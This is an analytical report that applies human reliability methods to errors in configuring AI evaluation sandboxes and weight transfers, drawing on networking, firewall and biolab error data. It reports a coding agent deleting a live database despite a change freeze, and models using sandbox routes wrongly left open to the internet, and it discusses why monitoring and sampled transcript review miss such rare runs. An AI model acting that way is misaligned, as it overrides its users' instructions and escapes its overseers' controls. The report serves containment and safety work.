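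The procedures rating has the greatest effect of the three adverse ratings. A clear specification would cut the total from 0.19 to 0.04, while removing the deadline stress would cut it only to 0.11. The procedures rating is also the hardest to choose. Whaley and colleagues call a document incomplete (20) if it lacks important information and poor (5) if it is ambiguous or inaccurate, though they admit that the two can be difficult to separate. Nobody has published the specification that Anthropic and Irregular worked from. If it never mentioned internet access, 20 would be the better rating, and more than half of such rules would be wrong.

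The multipliers are partly matters of judgement. Boring and Blackman describe the development of SPAR-H, which Blackman helped to create. They match "poor" procedures to a handbook value only three times the nominal one, although SPAR-H multiplies by five. A multiplier of three would lower the estimate for the egress rule from 0.19 to 0.12. The multiplier for having no procedure rose from 10 in the 1995 version to 50 in the 2005 version. The handbook values matched to the procedure ratings concern actions, but SPAR-H applies the same multipliers to judgement, which contributes nine-tenths of the 0.19. Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that real conditions may not combine by multiplication.

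Most rules at most laboratories presumably concern familiar tests with settings that staff have used before, so an annual estimate should not apply an HEP of 0.19 to every rule. If one rule in ten were written in a hurry from a poor specification and the rest under ordinary conditions, the average HEP would be 0.029. The rules written in a hurry would still produce about two-thirds of the errors, so a laboratory with limited time should review them first.

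### Transferring model weights with HEART

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British specialist J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s, needs the least information and is still widely used in the UK. The analyst chooses one of a short list of generic task types, each with its own nominal HEP. The next step is to identify error-producing conditions, which are HEART's equivalent of adverse PSFs. Williams assigned each condition a maximum effect, the factor by which it multiplies the HEP at its worst. The analyst decides what share of that maximum applies, from 0 to 1:

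Assessed effect = (maximum effect − 1) × share + 1

The HEP is the task type's nominal value multiplied by all the assessed effects.

Suppose an engineer at the imaginary laboratory copies a model's weights from guarded storage to the cluster that will run its evaluations. The engineer follows a written procedure, and a second person authorises the transfer, as in Anthropic's arrangements. The closest HEART task type is shifting a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking. Its nominal HEP is 0.003.

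Two conditions seem likely to apply. One is a conflict between immediate and long-term objectives. An engineer who has to deliver a model for testing within two days has a reason to raise the cap that slows outbound traffic and put off restoring it. The maximum effect is 2.5, and a share of 0.8 gives 1.5 × 0.8 + 1 = 2.2. The other condition is inexperience, on the assumption that some of the engineers rarely move weights. The maximum effect is 3, and a share of 0.5 gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.0. The result is:

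0.003 × 2.2 × 2.0 = 0.013

That is about one error in every 76 transfers. The engineer might copy the wrong version of the model, which exposes nothing, or leave a copy in a folder that too many people can open.

The shares are guesses, because Anthropic's disclosures do not show how strongly engineers feel the conflict or how often they practise. Fewer people with access could mean more practice for each of them, in which case inexperience should have a lower share. These two shares can only move the HEP between 0.003, with both at 0, and 0.023, with both at 1.

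Leaving a powerful condition off the list is a bigger risk. In HEART, a shortage of time to detect and correct errors has a maximum effect of 11. If the laboratory's deadline made that condition apply at half strength, the assessed effect would be 6 and the HEP would rise from 0.013 to 0.079. In a standard teaching example, an inexperienced operator must isolate a bypass route at a plant that may soon close. Five conditions, including low morale and a misjudged risk, raise the HEP from the same starting value of 0.003 to 0.27. HEART has no conditions that lower the HEP, so a cautious analyst who lists everything that might be wrong will always end up with a high number.

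The choice of task type matters even more, because adjusting the shares can't make up for choosing the wrong type. HEART has a similar type for shifting a system in a single attempt without supervision or procedures, and its nominal HEP is 0.26, almost 90 times as high. A transfer that follows the written procedure belongs to the first type, but one that an engineer improvises late at night because the usual route is too slow is closer to the second.

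The words "with some checking" mean that the 0.003 already includes some benefit from a second person. If the analyst also counts the authoriser in the chain's fourth term, the chance that checks miss the error, the same person will reduce the estimate twice. It is safest to count the authoriser once and record where.

HEART is quick to use because Williams had already condensed research on human performance into a few multipliers. However, he never fully released the data behind them, so an analyst cannot check whether the studies behind the "inexperience" multiplier involved tasks similar to moving computer files.

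### What IDHEAS-ECA adds

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) describes the most recent of these methods. NRC staff developed it because analysts had begun to apply HRA to situations existing methods did not cover, such as the use of portable emergency equipment. The Commission had also asked for either a single recommended model or guidance on when to use each model.

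IDHEAS-ECA divides a human action into five mental functions, whereas SPAR-H divides it into two parts. For setting up a sandbox, the five would be detection (noticing the network requirement in the specification), understanding (knowing that a shared network reaches the internet unless marked otherwise), decision-making (choosing the setting), action execution (entering the setting) and interteam coordination (agreeing the arrangement with the contractor). The action usually fails if any of these functions fails. The analyst estimates a probability for each relevant failure and adds these probabilities together.

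For laboratories that rely on outside testers, the most useful addition in IDHEAS-ECA is interteam coordination, which it treats as a function that can fail, separate from the quality of the documents. In SPAR-H, an analyst could put a misunderstanding between two organisations under procedures or under work processes, which Whaley and colleagues call a "catch-all". In the egress example, that choice alone changed the HEP from 0.19 to 0.09.

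IDHEAS-ECA has 20 performance-influencing factors, compared with eight PSFs in SPAR-H, in four groups: environment and situation, system, personnel, and task. Three of them (familiarity with the scenario, the availability and reliability of information, and task complexity) set the base probabilities, and the others adjust them. There are separate factors for interruption and distraction, for staffing, and for how transparent the system is to its operators. The transparency factor suits the unmarked shared network in Hawk. In SPAR-H, the analyst would have to stretch "ergonomics" to cover this and then choose between multipliers of 1, 10 and 50.

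The method also separates errors people make when they have enough time from failures caused by running out of time. For the latter, the analyst estimates how the time required and the time available vary, then calculates how often the task needs more time than is available. Suppose, for illustration, that the time needed to prepare an evaluation is normally distributed, with a mean of 40 hours and a standard deviation of 10 hours. With 72 hours available, the chance of not finishing is 0.0007. With 48 hours, it is 0.21, about 300 times higher. Irregular's usual range is 48 to 72 hours, but an analyst using SPAR-H might give both ends the same rating.

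The NRC designed IDHEAS-ECA for nuclear events in which failing to act in time is itself an error. A laboratory that runs out of time can postpone an evaluation, and the danger arises when staff start on schedule with the last steps undone. The time term would therefore need to be multiplied by the probability that staff go ahead anyway, which IDHEAS-ECA does not include.

The extra detail in IDHEAS-ECA requires more information. Its eight-step process starts with a narrative of what people do, what they know at each point and what could go wrong. Anthropic and Irregular could write such a narrative about their own misunderstanding, but an outsider can't because neither company has published what it told the other. An outsider's full IDHEAS-ECA estimate for that case would therefore consist mostly of guesses about the 20 factors.

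### Where the analyst has to guess

The three task values, 0.035, 0.19 and 0.013, can't be used to rank the jobs by danger. The first applies to favourable conditions and covers only omissions, the second applies to three adverse conditions and includes errors of judgement, and the third applies to two milder adverse conditions. Under ordinary conditions, the value for an egress rule is 0.011, less than a third of the value for the sandbox. To compare jobs, a laboratory has to assume the same working conditions for all of them and count the same kinds of error.

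Missing information also lowers the estimates. In SPAR-H, "insufficient information" has the same multiplier as normal conditions, and in the egress example three of the eight PSFs stayed at 1 only because nobody outside the company knows the facts. Fatigue could be among the causes, given the short turnarounds, and a rating of degraded fitness would multiply the HEP by five. Whaley and colleagues are right to reject adverse ratings without evidence, since otherwise analysts could produce any number they liked. But the resulting HEP is closer to a minimum, given the conditions the analyst knows about, than to a best estimate. Laboratory staff can fill most of these gaps with a few interviews.

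At the other extreme, a laboratory could rate everything as excellent and arrive at an implausibly small HEP. Whaley and colleagues suggest a floor of 0.00001 for a single error. They note that men in their forties have about a one-in-a-million chance per hour of dying from a heart attack, so an estimate near that level would have to include the chance that the worker dies during the task. They expect the HEPs of operators responding to plant events to lie between 0.1 and 0.0001. The values for sandboxes and weight transfers fall within that range, and the 0.19 for the egress rule is above it. That value could still be right, but it is a reason to ask whether engineers at any laboratory get one rule in five wrong under pressure.

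More than one person should rate the conditions. Kelly and Boring recommend using several qualified people who document their assumptions, put their names to their estimates and revise them after discussion. In one NRC case study, two human-factors specialists completed SPAR-H worksheets for an incident at the Indian Point 2 nuclear plant, and the analysts then combined the results. A laboratory could ask an engineer who writes egress rules and a colleague from another team to rate the same job separately. If one rates the specification as clear and the other as incomplete, the specification is probably ambiguous, and the laboratory can fix it before assigning an error probability.

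Boring and Blackman advise analysts to compare their results with the plant's history, and Kelly and Boring add that an expert's number should not replace measured data. The closest thing a laboratory has to a plant history is its record of configuration changes. Staff could take a few hundred past egress rules, compare each with what the test needed, and count the wrong ones. Unlike the multipliers, that count would be based on the work of the laboratory's own engineers, using its own tools.

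## How often do people make such errors in practice?

No AI laboratory has published a count of its wrong configuration changes. The nearest evidence comes from similar work elsewhere, such as running websites, replacing disks, routing internet traffic and maintaining firewalls. Much of this evidence is about 20 years old. Software now handles many of the routine steps, but somebody still has to decide what a system may connect to and set it up correctly.

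### Error rates and shares of incidents

Many published figures on human error give the share of incidents that people caused. Such a share can't serve as a human error probability (HEP) because it doesn't account for the number of opportunities for error.

Suppose two laboratories each have 20 outages in a year, and staff errors cause half of each laboratory's outages. If one laboratory made 10,000 changes that year and the other made 500, their rates of outage-causing errors are 0.001 and 0.02 per change, a twentyfold difference. If the first laboratory then buys better hardware and its other outages fall from 10 to 2, the share caused by staff errors rises from 50% to 83%, although its staff work as before.

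*Understanding BGP Misconfiguration* (Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson, 2002) cites studies of aircraft, bank databases and the telephone network in which operator error accounted for 20% to 70% of failures. The paper notes that human error matters more as the rest of a system becomes more reliable, which may be one reason why the shares vary so much.

### Experiments with operators

An experiment can supply the missing denominator for an error rate, because the researchers know how many times each person attempted the task. For *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (2004), Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues built a copy of an online auction site and asked 21 volunteers to maintain it. Fourteen were graduate students, and the rest were professional programmers or computing staff. The volunteers had a diagram of the system and written instructions for each task,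 and the researchers recorded every command.

The volunteers made 42 mistakes in 43 runs, and 24 of the mistakes were wrong configurations. That averages about one mistake per run, but the chance that a run goes wrong is lower, because some runs contained several mistakes and others none.

One task gives a usable rate. Fourteen people added a server to the site, which took about an hour, and only two did so without a configuration mistake or unnecessary disruption. The failure rate was 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86 per run. Some of these failures have no parallel in containment, such as those of the five operators who took the site offline by shutting down both web servers at once. In a closer parallel, three novices left the new server's name out of the last line of a configuration file, so it never received a request. The site kept working, and the novices didn't notice the mistake because they either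 skipped the logs or read the wrong ones. Most unintended internet access is a latent error of this kind.

In another task, eight people each moved the site's database to a faster machine. Nagaraja and colleagues describe the job in eight steps, which makes 64 steps across the eight people. The participants made five mistakes, or roughly 0.08 per step, compared with THERP's 0.003 to 0.01 for omitting a step. Part of the gap arises because a step such as "configure the database" contains many smaller actions, and because the five mistakes were not all omissions.

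One of the five left a barrier open. A novice set no password on the database's administrator account, so almost anyone could have run any command on it. One case in eight runs is a rate of 0.13, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.53. The missing password was the only one of the 42 mistakes that the researchers describe as a security vulnerability. One in 42 is far below the 20% of errors that open a route in the imaginary laboratory's example, but most of the tasks gave operators no barrier to leave open, so the experiment is weak evidence for the right value for containment.

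The volunteers were worst at working out what had gone wrong. When the researchers made the database's disk fail intermittently, three of the four experts who looked for the cause failed to find it after an average of two hours. Two of those three had seen log messages about the disk fault and ignored them. An intermittent fault is a hard case and four people are a tiny sample, but the result is a reason to be wary of using low error probabilities, such as SPAR-H's 0.01, for judgement about unfamiliar systems.

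Experts made mistakes in a large fraction of their runs, but they also did most of the hardest tasks, so their mistakes do not mean that experience is useless.

Brown's *Coping with Human Error* describes an experiment on a simpler job. Five technically skilled people replaced failed disks in storage arrays under three operating systems, each making six to nine repairs per system. They had training, printed step-by-step instructions and no pressure to finish. On the Linux system, 3 of 31 repairs ended in a fatal error that lost data, a rate of 0.10 with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.26. That rate is at the top of the range of 0.001 to 0.1 that Kishani and Asadi took from other industries. The other two systems had lower rates of fatal error. The rate for all errors, fatal or not, ranged from 8% to 23% of repairs, depending on the system.

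On two of the three systems, people still made these errors in later trials, after they had practised. The differences between systems suggest that design affects how often people make them, although some of the variation may be chance because there were so few participants.

Both experiments probably overstate the error rates of staff who maintain their own systems every day, because the volunteers were new to the equipment. The results are a better guide to an engineer's first few weeks on a new evaluation platform. A newcomer's error rate when setting up a sandbox could easily be several times the 0.035 calculated for an experienced engineer.

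### Errors on working networks

Field studies cover professionals doing their normal jobs, but they rarely record how many changes those people made. Mahajan and colleagues studied the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which internet networks use to tell one another which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to. Staff often write the settings for these announcements by hand. A wrong setting can make a network announce a block that should have stayed private, or pass on a route it should have filtered out.

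The researchers collected announcements from 23 vantage points for 21 days, beginning in late December 2001. They picked out changes that disappeared within a day and emailed the operators to ask whether each one was an error. From this they estimated that errors affected 200 to 1,200 address blocks a day, or 0.2% to 1.0% of the blocks in the global table.

The denominator of that percentage includes every existing block, most of which staff don't change on any given day, so it is not an HEP. Mahajan and colleagues also estimate that nearly three in four new announcements each day resulted from errors. This is closer to an error rate per change, but it overstates how often people made errors, because a single error could announce almost 1,000 blocks.

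The operators' replies are more useful as evidence about causes. Of 945 confirmed incidents in which a network accidentally announced blocks, 46% happened because staff relied on their internet provider to filter the announcement, and these staff were surprised to learn that it had spread further. Anthropic and Irregular may have relied on each other in the same way.

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that slips and mistakes were about equally responsible, but the balance depends on whether one counts incidents or address blocks. In their data, mistakes caused 54% of incidents and slips caused 26%, with the rest unclassified. Mistakes accounted for 37% of the affected address blocks and slips for 51%, because leaving out one part of a command can release hundreds of blocks. By either measure, an estimate that covers only omitted steps, as the THERP calculation for the sandbox did, would leave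 out a large part of the errors.

Only 13% of the confirmed incidents disrupted anyone's connection. In containment, errors that disrupt nothing are the most likely to stay in place. The method also excluded errors lasting longer than a day, so it would have missed a fault like Irregular's.

Firewall audits do pick up long-lasting errors, because they examine the rules in force at one moment. In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2010) checked rule sets from 84 corporate firewalls, collected between 2003 and 2005, for 36 types of error. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some source send any kind of traffic to any destination. More than 80% put few limits on outgoing email from internal machines, and 42% let in the Microsoft networking traffic that several internet worms had used to spread.

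These are rates per firewall, and staff may have edited each firewall hundreds of times. A rough conversion is possible. The median Check Point firewall in the sample had 79 rules. If every rule has the same independent chance p of allowing anything to anywhere, and 60% of such firewalls have at least one rule of this kind, then:

1 − (1 − p)⁷⁹ = 0.6, so p ≈ 0.012

This is close to the SPAR-H value of 0.011 for one egress rule under ordinary conditions, but the agreement is weak evidence. The calculation omits rules that staff had corrected or deleted, and it counts a rule they rewrote ten times as one opportunity for error. Wool also judged the firewalls against general security guidelines without asking what each company had intended. Some of the permissive rules may have been deliberate, which would make them poor policy or violations rather than errors in the HRA sense.

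The sample probably leans towards badly configured firewalls, as Wool acknowledges. The rule sets came from companies that wanted an audit and were willing to buy software for it from AlgoSec, which Wool co-founded.

Wool found that complexity predicted errors fairly well. For a Check Point firewall, he multiplied the number of rules by the number of network connections and added the number of defined objects, such as machines and groups of addresses. The expected number of error types was then roughly:

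8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

A firewall with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14 of the 36 error types, and one with a complexity of 10,000 would have about 22.

Newer software made no difference in this audit. It had made a small difference in Wool's first audit, a 2004 study of 37 Check Point firewalls. He thinks this was because global options controlled eight of the 12 errors on his earlier list, and Check Point had changed some of its default settings. Better defaults seem to have removed the errors that depended on defaults, while people kept writing bad rules at much the same rate.

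Dividing one published number by another can give a misleading failure rate, as with Google's network. Over two years in the mid-2010s, the company's staff wrote reviews of 103 large network failures, nearly 70 of which happened during planned work on the equipment concerned. Staff scheduled 585 such operations in a typical week, or about 61,000 in two years, which gives about 0.001 failures per operation. The true rate could be well above or below this, because staff did not write a new review when an earlier failure recurred, the weekly count left out some automated work, and the planned work did not always cause the failure. Google later reported that at least 58% of network outages in its data centres since 2018 had resulted from planned operations of this kind.

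Facebook's figures are also shares of incidents. In *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability*, Meza, Xu and colleagues (2018) classified thousands of the company's network incidents from 2011 to 2018.

| Root cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Undetermined | 29% |
| Maintenance | 17% |
| Hardware | 13% |
| Misconfiguration | 13% |
| Software bugs | 12% |
| Accidents, such as switching off the wrong device | 11% |
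| Capacity planning | 5% |

Meza and colleagues report twice as many human errors as hardware errors, but they count misconfiguration and software bugs as the human errors. To estimate staff error, an analyst would leave out the bugs and add the accidents, which changes the total only from 25% to 24%. Including maintenance failures would raise it to 41%, though some of those may have had other causes.

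These incidents also exclude the faults that Facebook's software repaired automatically. During one month in 2018, it fixed 99.7% of the faults it handled on the switches that connect racks of servers. The more hardware faults such software fixes, the larger the share of remaining incidents that people cause. Misconfiguration caused 9% of incidents in one of the studies that Meza and colleagues use for comparison and 38% in another. They suggest that Facebook's practice of reviewing every configuration change, and usually testing it on a few devices first, may explain why its share is lower than 38%.

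In an older comparison of three internet services, *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson similarly found that operator error was the largest single cause of failures in two of the three. Nagaraja and colleagues put the operators' share in that study at 19% to 36%. None of these percentages can be used as the second term of the chain.

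### Changes made by AI agents

These rates describe people, but AI agents now write many configuration files and carry out changes themselves. Human error rates can't be used to estimate an agent's error rate, so the estimate needs a separate term for it. The people who set the agent's permissions still have an HEP, and a single wrong permission can expose a system to every action the agent takes afterwards.

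In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database despite his instruction to freeze all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The agent could delete the database only because the set-up gave it write access to live data.

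A laboratory can measure an agent's error rate more easily than a person's, because it can give the agent the same set-up task hundreds of times and inspect every result. If 300 independent trials produce no error, the rate for that task is probably below 0.01, since a rate of 0.01 would produce at least one error about 95% of the time. The result would apply only to that version of the agent and to similar tasks. An agent that misreads an ambiguous specification may misread it the same way every time, so its errors could occur in large batches.

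### Errors in biological containment

Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens also depend on staff for containment, and US laboratories must report many of their failures. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, analysed two sets of these reports, mainly from laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. He attributed to human error 594 (79.3%) of 749 incidents reported to the Federal Select Agent Program from 2009 to 2015, and 86 (67.2%) of 128 incidents reported to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2004 to 2017.

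These are shares of incidents that may have exposed somebody to a pathogen. The first share depends heavily on how Klotz sorted the programme's seven categories. For example, he counts bites and scratches from infected animals as skill errors, although a careful handler can still be bitten. The NIH reports are often dozens of pages long, which made it easier to judge each case.

To estimate releases from incidents, Klotz argues that human error is mostly independent of the pathogen and the biosafety level, so records from work on less dangerous organisms can substitute for the scarce data on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The main release route he considers is a worker who goes home unaware of an infection or without reporting it. Using the federal programme's data from 2004 to 2010, he estimates about a 20% chance of a release if 10 laboratories work for 10 years on bird flu viruses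 altered to spread through the air between mammals.

If the laboratories are independent and equally risky, a 20% chance of at least one release over 100 laboratory-years corresponds to about 0.002 releases per laboratory per year. Klotz adds that the NIH data imply a probability five to ten times higher. Applied to the annual rate, that factor would raise the chance of at least one release over the same period to between 67% and 90%. It can't apply to the 20%, because the result would be 100% or more.

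The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory created one of these viruses, argues that careful design and procedures reduce such errors. Only experienced, extensively trained staff may enter the laboratory, and they handle animals in pairs. Klotz replies that most of Fouchier's account concerns mechanical systems, and that the laboratories in the NIH reports described similar training. He thinks working in pairs is a good idea and concedes that the effect of training is an open question. A national average could overstate the risk at an unusually careful laboratory, but nobody has shown by how much.

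In a 2016 study for the NIH, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific found no comprehensive human reliability analysis of a biological laboratory, so it borrowed error probabilities from transport, chemical plants and nuclear power. Incident reports can show what share of incidents involved human error, but they don't record how many times staff used a needle or opened a sample. Gryphon was therefore right that the probability of an error per task had to come from elsewhere, although Klotz considers the reports sufficient to quantify human error.

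Klotz's release estimate doesn't need an HEP, because it starts from incidents in working laboratories. Its weakest step is assuming that data on one pathogen apply to another. Four of the NIH reports involved tuberculosis, which spreads easily through the air and may infect staff more readily than other organisms. The contribution of human error is also less certain for infections than for exposures. Investigators confirmed human error as the cause in three of the 11 incidents relevant to the NIH estimate, but nobody knew how the other eight infections had happened.

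Klotz describes another way pathogens can escape, which is more like the sandbox cases. Staff often kill a pathogen so that colleagues can study it under lighter precautions, but the treatment sometimes fails. One US Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax bacteria to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years, believing the samples were dead. As with the open sandboxes, the work seemed normal to people who thought the danger had been removed. Klotz leaves these escapes out of his release estimate because nobody routinely collects data on them.

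### Measured rates beside HRA values

The table compares these figures with the usual HRA range of 0.001 to 0.1. The highest experimental rates are for whole tasks that took newcomers an hour or more, while many HRA values are for a single step or decision.

| Work | What was counted | Result | Compared with 0.001 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a server to a website (Nagaraja and colleagues) | 12 unsuccessful runs out of 14 | 0.86 per run | Far above |
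| Moving a database (Nagaraja and colleagues) | 5 mistakes in 64 steps | 0.08 per step | Near the top |
| Leaving a database without an administrator password (Nagaraja and colleagues) | 1 run out of 8 | 0.13 per run | Slightly above, but very uncertain |
| Replacing a disk on Linux, with loss of data (Brown) | 3 repairs out of 31 | 0.10 per repair | At the top |
| Replacing a disk, any error (Brown) | Error rates on three systems | 0.08 to 0.23 per repair | Near the top or above |
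| Writing a firewall rule that allows anything to anywhere (Wool) | Converted from 60% of firewalls, at 79 rules each | About 0.01 per rule | Within the range, but a rough conversion |
| Announcing internet routes (Mahajan and colleagues) | Wrongly announced blocks as a share of all blocks, per day | 0.002 to 0.01 | Not an HEP |
| Running Facebook's data centre networks (Meza and colleagues) | Misconfiguration as a share of incidents | 0.13 | Not an HEP |
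| Handling dangerous pathogens (Klotz) | Human error as a share of incidents | 0.67 and 0.79 | Not an HEP |

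## How many errors do checks, tests and monitoring catch?

HRA analysts use the word "recovery" for the detection and correction of an error before it does harm. Kelly and Boring apply the word to equipment as well as people, giving second checkers, alarms and automatic safety systems as examples. Recovery determines the fourth term in the chain, the chance that checks miss the error, which we assumed was 0.5 for the imaginary laboratory.

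A wrong network setting gives a laboratory up to five chances to notice it.

| Chance to notice | When it comes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer rereads the file | Minutes after the error | Anything the engineer wrongly believes to be correct |
| A second person reviews it | Before the change takes effect | Beliefs the reviewer shares with the engineer |
| A program tests the connection | Before the first run | Routes that nobody told the program to try |
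| A program or person monitors the run | When a model uses the route | Harmful actions that resemble permitted ones |
| Staff audit transcripts or environments | Days to months later | Events that the records don't show |

The human error probability of 0.035 for setting up a sandbox probably already includes the effect of rereading, because engineers tick off each step as they complete it. The first check to add to the estimate is therefore review by a second person.

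### What one checker is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer working independently would miss one error in ten, a rate written k below. THERP has five equations for the chance that the reviewer misses an engineer's error, one for each level of dependence between the two people. The last column applies each result to 1,000 sandbox set-ups, of which 35 are faulty before review.

| Dependence | Equation | Chance of a miss if k = 0.1 | Faulty set-ups left per 1,000 |
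|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 5.1 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 8.0 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 19 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 35 |

An independent reviewer reduces the HEP from 0.035 to 0.0035, while one who depends heavily on the engineer's judgement reduces it only to 0.019. The laboratory's assumed value of 0.5 is therefore close to the value for a single reviewer who is usually careful but highly dependent.

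Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five equations have the same form:

chance of a miss = a + (1 − a) × k

The weight a is 0, 0.05, 0.143, 0.5 or 1, depending on the level. One way to read the formula is that the reviewer repeats the engineer's failure in a share a of cases and works independently in the rest. The chance of a miss can therefore never fall below a, however careful the reviewer is. If training cut k from 0.1 to 0.01, an independent reviewer would leave a tenth as many faulty set-ups as before, but a highly dependent one would still leave 17.7 per 1,000, down from 19.3. A laboratory with a highly dependent reviewer would gain far more by finding a more independent reviewer than by training the current one.

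The weights have little support. Yang and Park report that the THERP handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park estimated the weights from records of students starting up a simulated reactor. For one pair of actions, five of 15 students failed the first and one of those five also failed the second, which gives a weight of about 0.2. For another pair, both students who failed the first action also failed the second, so the weight is 1. The estimates for all eight pairs range from about 0.2 to 1.

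These preliminary results are consistent with strong dependence, but they probably overstate it. Each pair in the published table has at least one student who failed both actions, and a pair with no such student would have had a weight of zero. The students were also carrying out successive steps of their own work, whereas a reviewer checking someone else's file is more likely to notice an error. The results therefore can't show which weight suits a configuration review.

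### When a second person is independent

Analysts using THERP divide work into small steps, such as pressing a button, and assume the steps are dependent unless they can justify treating them as independent. SPAR-H uses larger units of work, and Whaley and colleagues advise its users to treat dependence between those units as the exception and to justify it where they find it.

The SPAR-H worksheets suggest a level of dependence based on whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks happen close together in time and in the same place, and whether the second task comes with new cues. If an engineer checks their own file immediately at the same desk, dependence is complete. If somebody from another crew checks it much later, dependence is low, and the miss rate in the example is 0.145.

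But a laboratory could meet all the conditions for low dependence and still have a useless check. A contractor and its customer are different crews in different places, yet if each assumes that the other has tested the network, neither will find an open connection. Whaley and colleagues allow analysts to depart from the worksheet for reasons like this. They attribute dependence to a mindset, a wrong understanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next. Missing or misleading feedback reinforces it, and new information can break it. An open sandbox usually gives staff no feedback, because the AI test runs normally. A connection test that detected the opening would give them the new information.

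SPAR-H also has a rule for several checkers in a row. It sets dependence to at least moderate for the second checker and at least high for the third. Suppose the first checker is independent and each would miss 0.1 of errors when working alone:

If all three are independent: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Under the rule: 0.1 × 0.23 × 0.55 = 0.013

Under the rule, three checkers are about 13 times less effective than simple multiplication implies, and the third catches less than half of the errors the first two missed. Whaley and colleagues think analysts have applied the rule too widely. They limit it to checkers who stand at the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters, for example because they know and trust each other and the check doesn't use a form. A reviewer who reads a file the next day doesn't meet the first condition. A reviewer who approves a trusted colleague's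 changes without a checklist may be just as dependent, but the analyst would have to argue this from the circumstances.

The NRC's newer guidance, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), sorts dependence by cause into three types, all of which could occur in a hurried evaluation. Dependence is cognitive if the engineer and reviewer rely on the same ambiguous specification. It is consequential if the engineer finishes late and leaves the reviewer an hour instead of a day. It is resource-sharing if both need the one colleague who understands the network. The analyst looks for these effects wherever two tasks share a system, location, people, time or procedure, and raises the probability of the second error for each effect that applies. This is more useful to a laboratory than choosing one of five levels of dependence,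 because each type has a different remedy.

### Checks that failed in medicine and nuclear plants

Two medical accidents in Kelly and Boring's course material show how a check can fail even when staff carry it out. In one, in November 1991, a physicist preparing a radiation treatment picked up the wrong patient's chart and entered its settings into the machine. The physicist and a doctor then verified that the machine's printout matched the chart, which it did because the settings had come from that chart. After the treatment began, an observer happened to ask how long it would last. The doctor said about a minute and a half, the physicist said more than 400 seconds, and the disagreement led them to discover the error. By then the patient's lips had received an unintended dose of radiation.

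The formal check compared two copies of the same wrong information, while the observer's question drew on what each person separately expected. A reviewer who compares a sandbox's settings only with its specification can miss an error the same way the physicist did, because if the specification wrongly permits internet access, the settings will match it. Asking the customer whether the exercise should be closed to the internet, without first showing them the file, would be more like the observer's question.

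In the second accident, a year later, the alarm worked. A radioactive source that travelled through thin tubes stayed in a patient's body after her treatment. Three technologists and a doctor knew that the room's radiation monitor was flashing, but they believed it was faulty. They reset it and sent her back to her nursing home without using the available portable detector. The source remained in her body for almost four days. She died the day after it came out, and the NRC's medical consultant judged the radiation a probable contributing cause.

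An NRC tally of errors from 37 events at nuclear plants, which Kelly and Boring reproduce, also includes 15 cases where staff failed to correct deficiencies they already knew about. It lists another nine cases of inadequate testing after maintenance, five of inadequate testing of design changes and 10 of failing to identify a problem from trends and reports. The tally can't be used to calculate a miss rate because it leaves out the checks that worked.

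A laboratory could measure its miss rate by planting errors in files before review. If reviewers missed five of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.22. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. Reviewers may find most typing errors and still miss a wrong setting that came from an ambiguous specification, so a trial with only typing errors would underestimate the miss rate.

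### Tests before a run

An automated connection test avoids much of the dependence between people, because its result isn't affected by what anyone believes about the sandbox. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the sandbox is closed where it should be before every cyber evaluation. It also wants them to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length before the evaluation, because the evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

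People still write the test and decide what it tries. A test that requests only one web page could pass a sandbox that still lets data out through name lookups. The test could also fail unnoticed, for instance if it crashes and the system records the lack of a connection as a pass. Staff would expose that second fault by running the same test on a sandbox they have deliberately left open, with no model inside.

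Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, which removes one reason for a model to look for an open route.

### Why monitoring missed the 2026 cases

Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare events. If a laboratory reviews a random 1% of its transcripts, the chance of including at least one of seven harmful runs is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. Reviewing 10% raises that chance to only 52%, and the reviewer still has to recognise the harm.

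Real incidents are hard to recognise because, as Irregular pointed out, permitted attacks set off the same alarms. Their rarity makes this harder. Irregular's upper limit is one incident in 10,000 simulations. At that rate, even a very good monitor might catch 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flag only 1% of the others. Staff would then receive about 100 false alarms for every true one, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time.

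Anthropic searched old transcripts for public internet addresses. The same search would raise far fewer false alarms if a laboratory ran it on the network traffic of a closed exercise, because a model can mention an address in a transcript without contacting it.

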